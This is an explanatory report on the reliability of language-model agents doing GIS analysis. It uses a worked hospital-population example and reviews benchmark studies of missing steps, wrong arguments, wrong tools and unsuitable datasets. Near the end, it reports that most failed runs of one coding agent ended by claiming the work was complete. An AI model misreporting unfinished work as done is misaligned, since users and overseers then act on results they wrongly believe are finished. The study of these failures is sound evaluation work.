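# Reliability of geospatial analysis run by language models: wrong tools, data and filters, and how to detect them

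## How a language model runs a geographic analysis, and what a silent error is

A geographic information system (GIS) is software that stores, combines and measures data tied to places. The system many call the first true GIS ran on a Canadian government mainframe in the 1960s and kept an inventory of land (Li, Ning and colleagues, *GIScience in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The US Federal Emergency Management Agency draws its flood hazard zones by combining terrain, river and land-parcel data in a GIS, and those maps underpin $1.3 trillion of flood insurance (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, *GISAgentBench*, 2026).

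Until recently only a trained analyst could do this work, but language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of it. A user types a question in ordinary language, and the model picks the data, filters it, combines it and reports a number or a map. The result can be wrong even when nothing has visibly failed. Pothuri and colleagues, who build test tasks for such systems, write that a workflow can "run to completion without a single error and still be spatially wrong".

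### Layers, coordinates and operations

A GIS stores data in layers, and each layer normally covers one kind of thing, such as roads or schools. A vector layer is a table in which each row has a shape (a point, a line or a polygon) and values in attribute columns, such as a hospital's name or a district's population. A raster layer is a grid of cells, each with a value such as ground height. The QGIS Project's *Gentle GIS Introduction* (2026), a beginners' manual from the makers of a free GIS program, shows why position matters with an example. A health worker keeps a table that lists the disease, the date, and the latitude and longitude of the home for each of nine patients. The measles cases in January and February are easy to spot in the table, but the health worker needs a map to see that the mumps patients all live close together.

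A coordinate reference system (CRS) defines what a layer's coordinates mean on the ground and what unit they are in. A geographic CRS gives longitude and latitude in degrees. A projected CRS flattens the earth's surface onto a plane and usually uses metres. Degrees are a poor unit for measuring distance because lines of longitude converge towards the poles. One degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator, less than 70 km at London, and nothing at the poles. These figures come from geocompx's *Reprojecting geographic data*, a chapter of a textbook on geographic computing in Python. Reprojecting means converting a layer's coordinates from one CRS to another.

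The analyses described below rely mainly on a few operations. A buffer is the zone within a set distance of a feature, such as the ground within 1 km of a hospital. The software interprets that distance in the layer's map units, which the QGIS Project warns may be metres, feet or degrees. Dissolving merges overlapping buffers into a single shape. An overlay compares two layers by the area they share; an intersection, for example, keeps only the ground that both cover.

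A spatial join matches the rows of two layers by position rather than by a shared code. In one task set by Pothuri and colleagues, the model must find the New York borough that contains each address point and attach the borough's ID to the point. The join depends on a spatial predicate, a test of how two shapes relate, such as "within", "touches" or "intersects". People often don't specify the predicate in ordinary speech. For example, someone who asks for the features "inside" a boundary has not said whether to keep those that only touch it.

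### The agent loop and its two ways of acting

An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool or runs code, reads the result and decides the next step. *GISclaw* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a GIS agent built on a common three-part version of this loop. The model writes out its reasoning in plain language (the thought), then writes Python code (the action), and the system runs the code and returns the output or error message (the observation). The cycle repeats until the model ends the task. Variables persist between rounds, so the model can load a layer and inspect it before deciding what to do with it. GISclaw's standing instructions require the model to print each layer's columns, CRS and first few rows before any analysis.

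Agents act through either function calling or code generation. In function calling, developers supply a fixed set of named operations and the model fills in the arguments, such as a layer and a distance for a buffer. Each request is a tool call, and the ordered record of calls and results is the tool log. Pothuri and colleagues give every model they test the same 128 tools, including ten for buffers and proximity, eight for overlays and four for coordinate systems. In code generation, the model writes its own program, typically in Python with a library such as GeoPandas, which handles tables with a column of shapes.

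Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoJSON Agents*, compared the two approaches on 70 tasks, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent that wrote code solved 68 tasks and the one that called functions solved 60, while the best general-purpose model without either approach solved 34. An agent that calls functions is limited to those its developers included, though Luo and colleagues found it steadier on structured operations. Code can express almost any analysis but can fail in more ways. GPT-4o is now an old model and the tasks used a single file format, so the trade-off probably generalizes better than the scores.

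Both kinds of agent build chains in which each step uses the layer that the previous step produced, so an early mistake carries into every later step. The reference solutions in GISAgentBench average 11.7 tool calls, and the longest has 43. Longer chains are also more likely to contain a mistake. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get a whole 12-step chain right only 54% of the time.

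Such agents are already available outside research labs. *How Geospatial AI Is Transforming Common GIS Workflows* (Perez, 2026), an article on Esri's own site, reports that the company, which makes the ArcGIS mapping software, offers an assistant in its desktop program that runs analyses and creates buffers from plain-language requests. Esri has also opened its tools to outside agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. According to Esri's *ArcGIS Pro 3.8 assistant (beta)*, the assistant has one mode that performs actions and another that writes Python.

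Google Earth has a chat assistant. Google's sample requests include drawing a 5 km buffer around chosen places and counting the features within 1,000 feet of a bus stop. Google lists as a known issue that the assistant may interpret words like "near" and "large" arbitrarily.

Global Nature Watch is a chat interface to forest and land data from the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation. The assistant carries out geospatial analysis itself, according to the *Global Nature Watch* project page from Development Seed, the firm that built it. WRI's *Global Nature Watch* webinar notice describes the system as experimental and in preview. WRI's *From Global Data to Local Action* presents it as a personal geospatial assistant for people who have no GIS specialists. Without specialists, these users are poorly equipped to notice an error such as a wrong buffer.

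### One question, worked through

To illustrate the steps, this section uses an invented county at 60° north, with 400,000 residents spread evenly over 200 km², or 2,000 people per km². It has 8 hospitals, all more than 2 km from one another and well inside the county border. The task is to find how many people live within 1 km of a hospital in straight-line distance.

An agent that answers correctly goes through seven steps:

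1. Choose the layers. It needs the hospitals as points, and census tracts (small counting areas) as polygons with a column for the number of residents. Both layers cover the whole state and come in degrees.
2. Filter to the county. This leaves 8 hospitals, and tracts that add up to 200 km² and 400,000 people.
3. Reproject both layers to the same projected CRS, with metres as the unit.
4. Buffer each hospital by 1,000 metres. The result is 8 circles of π km² each, about 3.14 km².
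5. Dissolve the circles into one shape of 8π km², about 25.1 km².
6. Overlay that shape on the tracts. Where the edge of a circle cuts through a tract, the piece inside gets a share of the tract's residents in proportion to its area.
7. Sum the residents of all the pieces inside the shape.

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand:

8 × π × 2,000 ≈ 50,265 people.

That is about one resident in eight. Dissolving the circles changes nothing here because the hospitals are more than 2 km apart, so their 1 km circles cannot overlap. If two hospitals were closer together, an agent that skipped this step could count the people in the overlap twice. All the circles also lie inside the county, so the border doesn't cut off any of their area.

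A correct run will return slightly less than 50,265, because GIS software draws a circle as a polygon with many short sides. With 64 sides to each circle, the total is about 50,185. Any comparison with the right answer therefore has to allow a small tolerance.

### Loud and silent errors

A loud error is one that somebody notices because the program stops with a failure message or the result is plainly absurd. A silent error produces a plausible result without a failure message.

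Loud errors are mostly harmless to an agent. If the model writes code that sums a column named "population" when the column is actually named "residents", the program halts, and the model reads the error message and corrects the name in the next round. The agent built by Han and colleagues also stores past errors so that it does not repeat a failed approach.

An absurd result, by contrast, needs a person to catch it. In July 2026 the US State Department showed a map of Africa at the AIDS 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro. DeFrank (2026) reported in *State Department Map Incorrectly Labels African Countries at AIDS Conference* that the map named six countries and the lines from all six names led to the wrong places. Nigeria appeared landlocked in the Sahara and Mozambique in the Horn of Africa, according to *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*, a Reuters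 report in The Jerusalem Post. Attendees posted screenshots online. The department took "full responsibility" and said a team member had hastily changed the slides before the event.

The map was a generated image, not the result of an analysis. Reuters found a watermark in it that indicates OpenAI's tools, and *US State Department AI-Generated Map Error Causes Misinformation at AIDS Conference*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists the system's task as content generation. The case therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents choose a wrong layer or buffer. The error was visible because many people in the audience knew where Nigeria is. No program had flagged it, and whoever approved the slide had let it through.

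In the hospital example, the equivalent error would be to skip step 3 and set a buffer distance of 1000 while the layer is still in degrees. A thousand degrees is nearly three times around the globe, so the buffer covers the entire county and the overlay keeps every tract. The agent then reports that 400,000 people live within 1 km of a hospital. That is the county's whole population, so anyone who knows the figure will notice the error.

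Now suppose the agent reports 25,000, half the correct figure. It would report roughly this number if working in degrees had made each buffer half its proper width. The number is positive, well below the county's population and believable for 8 hospitals, so it would pass as correct. A reader could catch the error by multiplying area by density, but only because this county's population is evenly spread. Real residents cluster, often around hospitals, and then this check doesn't work.

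An error that triggers a warning can still be silent for the user. The geocompx chapter buffers a point in London by 1 degree, as a crude stand-in for 100 km. GeoPandas warns that the results are "likely incorrect" but still returns the polygon. A careful agent would read the warning and reproject the point. If the agent carries on instead, the warning stays in the program's output and the user sees only the final figure.

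This limits how far the loop can correct itself. When Han and colleagues had models write GIS code in a single pass, the models often produced valid programs that did the wrong thing, such as converting the CRS incorrectly or putting a satellite image's bands in the wrong order. They concluded that an agent needs feedback from running its code. That is surely right for code that crashes, but a faulty conversion that runs cleanly produces no error message for the model to react to, so the model can catch it only if it happens to inspect the intermediate layer and sees that it looks odd. Repeated rounds of repair would therefore probably remove the errors that crash the code and leave the silent ones in the finished work.

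Degrees are only one source of such errors. *GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) lists others that don't stop a script from running: totals over the wrong kind of area, places missing from a table because their count is zero, and straight-line distance used in place of road distance. It also mentions negative travel times, which a reader would notice if the column were displayed. Xiao, Xiao and Zhang object to all of these because they change the question being answered. If a planner wants the walking distance to a hospital and the agent measures a straight line, the number is correct for the straight line, but the planner will mistake it for the walking distance.

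## Choosing the wrong operation or leaving one out

An agent that has the right data can still pick a tool that computes something other than what the user asked for, leave out a step, take the steps in the wrong order, or call the right tool with the wrong arguments. Any of these mistakes can produce a silent error, and findings differ across studies of GIS agents on which is most common.

### The four errors in the hospital question

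Suppose the hospital layer in the county example lists one hospital twice, perhaps under an old name and a new one. The layer then has nine points, and two of the nine circles lie exactly on top of each other. Dissolving merges the pair, so a careful agent still gets 50,265 people without ever noticing the duplicate. An agent that leaves out this step counts one hospital's neighbours twice:

9 × π × 2,000 ≈ 56,549 people.

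That is 12.5% too high, and nothing in the run looks unusual. The same omission was harmless when each hospital appeared once, so nobody can tell from the list of steps alone whether it matters.

An ordering error occurs if the agent buffers before it reprojects. Because the layer is in degrees, the agent might convert 1 km to about 0.009 degrees, which is correct from north to south. But at 60° north, a degree of longitude is only half as long as a degree of latitude, so each buffer becomes an ellipse 2 km tall and 1 km wide, with half the correct area. Reprojecting afterwards converts the coordinates but doesn't correct the shape, and the agent reports about 25,000 people.

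Suppose the agent uses the wrong tool, replacing the overlay, which cuts tracts along the edge of the circle, with a spatial join, which matches whole tracts. For simplicity, assume the tracts are squares 1 km wide, with each hospital in the middle of one and no tract near two hospitals. Each circle touches nine tracts, so a join with the predicate "intersects" returns 8 × 9 × 2,000 = 144,000 people. With "within", the join counts only the central tract of each circle, for a total of 16,000.

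A model can get an argument wrong simply by taking the buffer distance to be the full width of the circle and entering 500 instead of 1,000. A circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area, so the total falls to 12,566. Someone who doesn't know the county could believe any of these figures.

### GISAgentBench

Pothuri and colleagues measured how often agents complete realistic chains of operations correctly. Their benchmark, GISAgentBench, has 349 tasks from GIS Stack Exchange, a public forum where practitioners ask for help. They began with about 110,000 threads, filtered them by keyword and then with a language model, and kept problems that needed several operations and could run on fixed data. The original answers are online and may be in models' training data, so the researchers moved every task to new data from one of six areas, such as New York City or the Randstad in the Netherlands.

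Six models attempted every task with the same 128 tools and a limit of 50 calls. Each task specifies the file that the agent must deliver, and a run succeeds only if the file has the required structure and its values match a reference output to within 0.01%. In the hospital example, this tolerance is about 5 people, whereas approximating each circle with a 64-sided polygon changes the total by about 80. Pothuri and colleagues also calculate a closeness score from 0 to 1, which gives partial credit for correct rows, values and shapes.

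| Model | Strict success | Closeness | Tool calls per task | Calls that returned an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 0.663 | 25.5 | 2.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 29.5% | 0.606 | 15.8 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.5% | 0.595 | 28.5 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 0.538 | 13.6 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 0.436 | 22.4 | 12.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 0.380 | 22.1 | 9.5% |

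The best model solved 114 of the 349 tasks. Closeness scores are two to three times higher than strict success, but they include the successful runs, which score 1 or nearly 1. Failed runs alone average about 0.5 for Gemini and about 0.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. So a typical failure gets part of the work right but is off by more than a rounding difference. The agents recovered shapes more reliably than complete tables with correct values.

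Tasks that measure spatial patterns, such as clustering and proximity, had the lowest scores for both strict success and closeness. Terrain tasks had the second-lowest strict success but the highest closeness, because long chains of raster operations often finished with results just outside the tolerance.

Tool errors were rare by comparison. Gemini averaged fewer than one failed call per task, yet it got two thirds of the tasks wrong. Models with fewer tool errors tended to solve more tasks, so the error rate is some indication of a model's general ability, but a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

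### What went wrong in the failed runs

The six models made 2,094 runs in total, and about 1,600 failed. Pothuri and colleagues labelled the causes of 1,381 of these failures. A run can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Label | Share of 1,381 failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing required operation | 28.3% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 18.4% |
| Work repeated or undone | 14.4% |
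| All operations present, cause unknown | 14.1% |
| Task that every model fails alike | 13.8% |
| Wrong tool | 13.4% |
| Output never delivered | 9.9% |
| Wrong parameter or formula within a call | 7.8% |
| Tool failure without recovery | 3.4% |
| Original row identifiers not respected | 2.8% |
| Gap in CRS handling or reprojection | 2.8% |
| Output delivered too early or unsorted | 1.9% |
| No cause assigned | 16.8% |

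In a land-cover task from the Netherlands, the agent had to turn a raster into polygons in the national projected CRS. Claude 4.6 Opus converted the raster in a single call without reprojecting it, so the polygons were still in degrees. No tool reported an error. None of the six models passed this task, although it carried no warning of a special pitfall.

The most common ordering error was to compute slope from an elevation raster before changing the cell size, instead of after. The order can change the result greatly. For example, in a row of 10 m cells with heights of 0, 10, 0 and 10 m, the slope between any two neighbours is 100%, and averaging the slopes still gives 100%. If the agent first averages the heights in pairs, it gets two cells that are both 5 m high, and the slope between them is zero. Both calculations are valid, but they describe the ground at different scales, and the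 user's task determines which one is needed.

The wrong tools that agents chose often had names that sounded right. Typically, agents chose a plain spatial join when they needed one that also sums or counts the matches. One real task, similar to the hospital example, was to draw a 1 km circle around each San Francisco Bay hospital and keep only the part closer to that hospital than to any other. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced several of the reference steps with one specialised tool and skipped two repairs of faulty shapes. Its nine calls ran without an error, but it scored zero for closeness. Claude 4.6 Opus was the only model that passed.

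The 7.8% for errors within a call is probably too low. The runs labelled "cause unknown" contained every required operation in a valid order, with no error visible in the tool names, but a wrong distance or column would not be visible there. If all of these runs had a wrong argument, the share would be about 22%, still below the share for missing steps but above the share for wrong order.

The 28.3% for missing steps, by contrast, may be too high, because it counts an operation as required if the reference solution uses it, and there is often another way to get the same result. Claude 4.6 Opus left out a repair step when it drew an inner boundary for Harris County in Texas, but still passed because the county's outline had no defects to repair. In a separate analysis of the steps, Pothuri and colleagues found that in 156 of the 349 tasks, at least one successful model skipped an operation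 used in the reference solution. A missing step in a failed run is therefore a likely but not certain cause of the failure.

Some failures are also open to dispute. One task asked for a point inside each San Francisco Bay neighbourhood, with coordinates in metres. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the points before reprojecting, so they differed slightly from the reference points. It scored zero, although its points were also inside the neighbourhoods and would have worked for placing map labels.

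### Do known pitfalls predict failure?

GIS experts tagged each task in advance with the problems that lead human analysts into error. CRS mismatches apply to 244 tasks, ambiguous boundaries to 180, faulty shapes such as overlapping or self-crossing polygons to 113, raster cells without data to 90, and unit mismatches to 47. Pothuri and colleagues conclude that the tags predict failure, and that faulty shapes and CRS mismatches are the most harmful.

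Their numbers support this for faulty shapes and only weakly for CRS mismatches. Across the six models, tasks with the CRS tag succeed at a rate of 0.220, against 0.238 for all tasks. The tag covers 70% of the benchmark, so the overall figure mostly reflects the tagged tasks themselves. A fairer comparison is with the 105 tasks that lack the tag:

(0.238 × 349 − 0.220 × 244) ÷ 105 ≈ 0.28.

The gap is about 6 percentage points. Six models' attempts at the same task are not independent, and counting them cautiously as a single trial gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

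Tasks with faulty shapes succeed 15.2% of the time, compared with about 28% for the rest. The 13-point gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. These tasks usually need an extra repair step, and some of the gap may come from having more steps to get right.

The other tags don't predict failure. Tasks with missing raster data have a success rate of 0.241, about the same as the rest, and those with ambiguous boundaries or unit mismatches do better than average, at 0.269 to 0.277. Coordinate systems still matter, because nearly every realistic task involves them and a skipped reprojection may appear in the failure table as a missing operation. But the tag is of little use for picking out which analyses to distrust.

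GISAgentBench has other limits that affect how far to trust its figures. Each model attempted each task only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs, and the small gaps between neighbouring models may not hold. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was not among those tested, drafted the reference solutions, and three experts among the co-authors then traced them by hand. They found drafts that ran to completion but were wrong, including areas measured in degrees and slopes computed from unprojected elevation data. The experts may have missed some errors, so some of the tasks that all six models fail may themselves be faulty.

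The runs date from July 2026, and the tested models are no longer the strongest available. Fable 5's drafts suggest that a stronger model still makes silent errors, even when it can access the data directly and write its own checks, but Pothuri and colleagues don't report how often these errors occurred.

### Missing tool calls in GeoNatureAgent

Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark*, found an even larger share of missing operations. They tested nine models on 93 questions about erosion, land cover and suitability for absorbing carbon dioxide in Spain and Portugal. The agents had 16 tools, most of which did a large task in one call, such as comparing two provinces. The agents were supposed to decline a few questions that had no valid answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 60.8%, and Gemma-3-27B scored lowest, at 15.8%.

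Across all models and repeated attempts, 1,429 runs failed. A missing tool call accounted for 68.0% of these failures and wrong data for 9.7%. Diaz-Ireland and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is choosing tools rather than interpreting data.

The scoring makes the contrast look sharper than it is. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a longer paper by Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, explains that each failed run gets only one label, for the first check it fails. The scorer checks for missing tools first, then for a missing chart, and finally for wrong numbers, so a run that skipped a tool and reported a wrong number counts only as a missing-tool failure. The share of failures with wrong data could therefore be anywhere from 9.7% to 78%.

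This ordering does not affect the 68.0%, because the scorer checks for missing tools in every run. But the scorer counts a tool as missing whenever the task's creators expected it and the agent did not call it, so an agent that reaches the right answer with other tools still fails. The label also mixes two of the four errors. On some ranking questions, agents called the tool that analyses a single area instead of the one that ranks provinces, and the scorer recorded this wrong choice as a missing tool.

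Some of Gemma's tool calls were counted as missing because the test software could not at first read their format. After Diaz-Ireland and colleagues extended the software, the share of Gemma's runs without any tool call fell from 96% to 68%. The remaining runs, about 190, could account for up to a fifth of all missing-tool failures. The combined results for the nine models therefore understate how well the better ones choose tools.

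Scores depend heavily on how strict the grading is. For example, every model failed a question about whether the Spanish province of Murcia or Córdoba is better suited to carbon dioxide storage. The two are practically tied in the data, at 68.5% and 68.4%. Most models never called the comparison tool, and the few that did lost the point because of how they phrased the answer. When Diaz-Ireland and colleagues give partial credit for each check passed, the top four models score 86 to 90%.

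They then added ten tasks, mostly comparisons, to test whether close values were the real difficulty. A comparison with a gap of 45 percentage points was no easier than one with a gap of 0.6, so close values were not the cause. The agent could reach the Portuguese data through only one tool, so it had to call that tool repeatedly and combine the results, and many runs hit the round limit before finishing. Claude Sonnet 4 passed none of its 18 comparison runs under the strict rules, but passed 83% when the scorer ignored the limits. A user would notice an unfinished run, so these failures are less dangerous than a wrong number stated confidently.

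Revising the standing instructions also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the same questions from 25.8% to 48.4%. An organisation could probably eliminate many of these missing calls without waiting for a better model.

### Wrong arguments in GeoAgentBench

In *GeoAgentBench*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify the arguments passed to the tools as the main difficulty. They tested seven models on 53 tasks with 117 tools. Most of the tasks come from an earlier benchmark and the rest from a GIS textbook. Each tool performs one small operation, and the agent often has to infer arguments the user never stated, such as a coordinate system's code or a grid's cell size.

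Their measure, parameter execution accuracy, compares the agent's calls with the steps of a reference solution:

accuracy = reference steps with the right tool and equivalent arguments ÷ all reference steps.

For each reference step, the scorer uses the agent's last call to that tool, so an agent that fails and then corrects itself is not penalized. It also accepts different names for intermediate files. With the simplest agent design, which receives error messages but has no explicit reasoning step, no model scored above 43.0%.

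In this low figure, a step that the agent leaves out counts against it in the same way as a step with a wrong argument. If each of the seven steps in the hospital question were one call, an agent that skipped dissolving and passed a distance of 500 would score five out of seven, or 71%, and the score alone wouldn't show that one mistake was an omission and the other a wrong argument.

The leading model in that test called 82.6% of the different tools in the reference solutions but got only 43.0% of the steps fully right. This suggests that when it chose the right tool, it filled in the arguments correctly only about half the time. That estimate is rough because the first figure counts each tool once and the second counts every step.

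The paper is not entirely clear about which models produced these results. Its text lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its results tables list Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The two Claude versions are several generations apart, so the scores are a poor guide to what any particular model can do.

### Why the three studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which errors each study can detect. Pothuri and colleagues can identify a missing or misplaced operation from the list of tools, but a wrong argument often ends up among the unexplained failures. Diaz-Ireland and colleagues check for missing tools first and stop at the first failed check. Yu and colleagues compare the arguments of each step, so they find wrong arguments that a list of tool names would not show.

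Tools also differ in how hard they are to call correctly. A tool that compares two provinces needs little more than their names and an indicator, so most of the difficulty is knowing that the tool exists and when to use it. An interpolation tool needs grid bounds, a cell size and a statistical model, so there are many more ways to call it wrongly. Developers could reduce errors in call order and arguments by combining small tools into larger ones, but the agent would then depend more heavily on choosing the right large tool.

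All three studies also compare the agent's steps with one accepted solution at some point, though other steps can lead to a right answer. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a reanalysis of published results for remote-sensing agents, found that task success exceeded the correctness of the steps by up to 24.5 percentage points, with the largest gap for the old GPT-3.5 model. Some agents evidently reach an accepted result through faulty steps, which may fail when the data change, as with the hospital listed twice.

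The three percentages therefore can't be averaged into one rate for each kind of error. The best-supported conclusion is that planning errors and wrong arguments are both common, and that most of them occur in calls that return no error.

### Planning before acting

Writing the whole plan first might help agents that lose track of the steps. Yu and colleagues tested this with four agent designs. The first is the simplest, and the second uses the usual loop of thought, action and observation. The third writes a complete plan and then carries it out without changing it. The fourth, their own Plan-and-React, also starts with a complete plan but runs the usual loop within each step. If a tool fails because a polygon crosses itself, for example, the agent can repair the polygon and try again without abandoning the plan.

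With the fixed plan, every model's map score was below 4 out of 100. Another language model assigned these scores by comparing each map with a reference. One wrong file name or coordinate system was enough to break every later step.

Plan-and-React did much better than that, but its advantage over the usual loop is smaller than claimed. Yu and colleagues report better performance on almost all measures, particularly parameter accuracy. But parameter accuracy was lower with Plan-and-React than with the usual loop for four of the seven models, including Claude, which dropped from 54.2% to 46.1%. The other three models gained between 0.6 and 3.5 points. Map scores rose for six models and fell for Gemini, from 64.3 to 52.9. Claude's one-point gain was well within the variation between repeated scores. Planning seems to help models finish the map but does not reliably help them fill in the parameters.

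A newer test by Google researchers points to a similar conclusion. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with the same tools, once in the usual loop and once with a planning stage and extra rules for carrying out the plan. With these additions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on 76 open-ended problems rose from 52.2 to 62.7 out of 100, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 50.8 to 47.6. On questions with one definite answer, the additions brought no consistent gain to either model. The planning stage and the extra rules were always used together, so the test can't separate their effects.

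The run records suggest why a plan helped Flash. Without one, it tried to look up the answers to many questions about floods, fires and other hazards. In a third of its runs on such questions, it began by loading only the web-search tools, and in most of these runs it never did any geographic analysis. These runs scored below 10 on average. A plan largely prevented this wrong first choice.

Slonim and colleagues think that Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing because it followed the plan and the rules too strictly. A plan written before the agent has seen any data can't anticipate every step. Flash departed from the plan more readily, for instance by writing custom code. Planning therefore seems useful for open-ended questions, but it needs testing with the model that will use it.

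### Newer results

The same study gives context for the 32.7% from GISAgentBench, because both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Google's tools, the model correctly answered 84.8% of 44 satellite-data questions. Slonim and colleagues accepted an answer if it matched the reference to two significant figures. By that rule, the hospital answer of 50,185 from 64-sided circles would pass, but the 56,549 from the duplicated hospital would still fail.

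The tasks and tools also differed, so tolerance alone does not explain the 52-point gap. The gap does mean that 32.7% is not a general estimate of how often an agent gives a useful answer. An agent with well-prepared tools, given a short question with one numerical answer, is much more likely to succeed than one that must carry out a long chain of operations and deliver a complete file. Even on the short questions, about one answer in seven was wrong, and on the nine hardest, between a fifth and a quarter were wrong.

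*GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general-purpose coding agents on 40 disaster-response tasks. OpenAI's Codex scored 0.879 on a scale that gives partial credit, ahead of the other general agents. The researchers' own system, made up of four specialist agents and a coordinator, scored 0.940. The coordinator checks that each required intermediate result exists before moving on, which addresses one kind of missing step, where an agent relies on a layer it planned but never produced. The specialist system's largest gains were in choosing data and in handling place and time. However, partial credit can hide many incomplete analyses, so these scores give little indication of how many of the 40 tasks were right from start to finish.

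A benchmark outside GIS shows how far average scores can exceed the share of workflows that pass in full. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 on 97 multi-stage workflows in six scientific fields. Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, but only 3.1 to 20.6% of the workflows passed in full. Of the failed runs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 75.5% ended with a message that the work was complete.

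## Choosing the wrong dataset, or answering when none fits

An agent can perform every operation correctly and still report a wrong number because it loaded a layer that didn't suit the question. Many tests can't detect this error because they supply the data. *UrbanDS* (2026), a paper about an agent system for city data, points out that data-science benchmarks usually do this. In ordinary use, the agent often has to find the data itself, and sometimes the data it needs don't exist.

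### What makes a dataset fit the question

Whether a dataset fits a question depends on its theme, area, date, resolution and unit of observation. The theme is what the dataset describes, such as hospitals. The area and date have to match the place and time in the question. The resolution is the size of the smallest patch of ground that has its own value. The unit of observation is what a single row or count represents, such as one resident counted at home or one employee counted at work. An accurate, current dataset can still fail on one of these properties. For example, a count of people at their workplaces is suitable for planning lunch-hour buses, but not for finding out where people live.

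In the invented county, 50,265 people live within 1 km of one of the 8 hospitals. Suppose the catalogue also lists a layer called "Health facilities", which holds the county's 20 clinics and no hospitals. If the clinics are also more than 2 km apart and well inside the border, an agent that picks this layer and then follows all seven steps correctly will report:

20 × π × 2,000 ≈ 125,664 people.

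Now suppose the agent loads the right hospitals but takes its "population" column from a table of daytime workers. If 3,000 people work in each square kilometre around the hospitals, the total is:

8 × π × 3,000 ≈ 75,398 people.

Both runs are clean, with the right units, buffers and overlay. The table adds an example for each of the other three properties.

| Property | Unfit layer | Reported total |
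|---|---|---|
| Theme | 20 clinics instead of 8 hospitals | 125,664 |
| Unit of observation | Workers instead of residents | 75,398 |
| Area covered | Hospitals of the largest city only, 5 of the 8 | 31,416 |
| Date | A census from when the county had 340,000 residents | 42,726 |
| Resolution | A single population figure for the whole county | 50,265 |

The last total is correct only because this county's residents are evenly spread. Elsewhere, a coarse layer can give a badly wrong count. For example, suppose a hospital is in the middle of a compact town with 25,000 people on 5 km², and a single 25 km² cell of a population grid contains the town and empty fields. About 15,700 people live within 1 km of the hospital, but the grid gives about 3,100 because it spreads the townspeople over the whole cell.

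Researchers have begun to write such requirements in a form that a program can check. *GeoFitBench-LLM* (Vahdat, Badard and Lamontagne, 2026) uses twelve fields to describe each dataset a question needs. These include theme, area, time coverage, resolution and data format, plus a field for any other attribute without which the analysis would be invalid. In the hospital example, that field could contain "counts residents at their home address". For their disaster-response tasks, Danish and colleagues record the expected sources, area and event date, and their evaluation flags forbidden sources and claims that the evidence doesn't support. The event date matters because a map of last year's flood can look just like this year's.

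### How agents look for data, and where they go astray

The simplest way to let a model choose a dataset is to give it a list of titles. *GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) gave its agent 50 datasets with short descriptive titles, sorted into statistical tables, vector layers and rasters, and the agent had to choose a title from the list to load a dataset. A short title may leave out the year, the coverage or the unit of observation. For example, "Population" would describe both a count of residents and a count of daytime workers. After loading a table, the agent also saw its length, its columns and how many cells were filled, which can reveal a gap in the data but not what a column counts.

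Metadata, the publisher's description of a dataset, can settle such questions if the publisher included the answer. It typically has a summary, a publication date and an explanation of each field. The publication date can mislead, because a city can publish old counts this year. *UrbanTrace* (2026) describes a test of whether a model finds datasets better when it has descriptions and automatic profiles of their contents than when it has only their names.

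A large catalogue has too much metadata for a model to read in full, so the agent searches it first. Keyword search misses descriptions that use different words from the query. An embedding search compares meanings instead. A separate model turns the query and each dataset's description into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the search ranks datasets by how close their embeddings are in direction to the query's. Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *OGD4All*, give the example of a question about "bicycles in the city", which an embedding search can match to a dataset described only as "urban cycling".

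But an embedding measures whether two texts are about similar things, not whether a dataset can answer a question. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* that a dataset can score well because its description mentions related concepts, even if it lacks the variable the researcher needs. For the hospital question, a table of hospital employees by district could easily rank above a census table whose description never mentions hospitals.

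Agents also fetch data from outside services, such as a map provider's place search. *Spatial-Agent* (2026) includes a manual review of 68 wrong answers from such an agent. In 45.6% of them, the service had returned incomplete or poor data, and in 33.8% the search results didn't match what the agent was looking for. These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often such searches go wrong overall. They suggest that the planning was mostly sound and that the agent too readily accepted what the service returned.

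### How often models find the right data

Before searching, an agent has to work out which datasets the question requires. Vahdat and colleagues tested this step alone, with 48 requests and no catalogue. In one request, the user wants the hospitals in Montreal within 300 metres of a main road, the neighbourhoods that contain them, and the schools in those neighbourhoods. The analysis needs four layers: hospitals, roads, neighbourhood boundaries and schools. A model that omits the boundaries might instead count schools near each hospital, which would answer a different question.

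The 48 requests cover 16 kinds of difficulty, such as abbreviations, ambiguous place names and dates relative to an event, each at three levels. At the easiest level, the request more or less names the dataset. At the middle level, the model must infer supporting layers from the purpose of the analysis. At the hardest level, it must identify the inputs that go into something nobody measures directly. Another language model compared each list of datasets with the reference.

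| Model | Complete set of datasets found | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 66.7% | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 77.8 |
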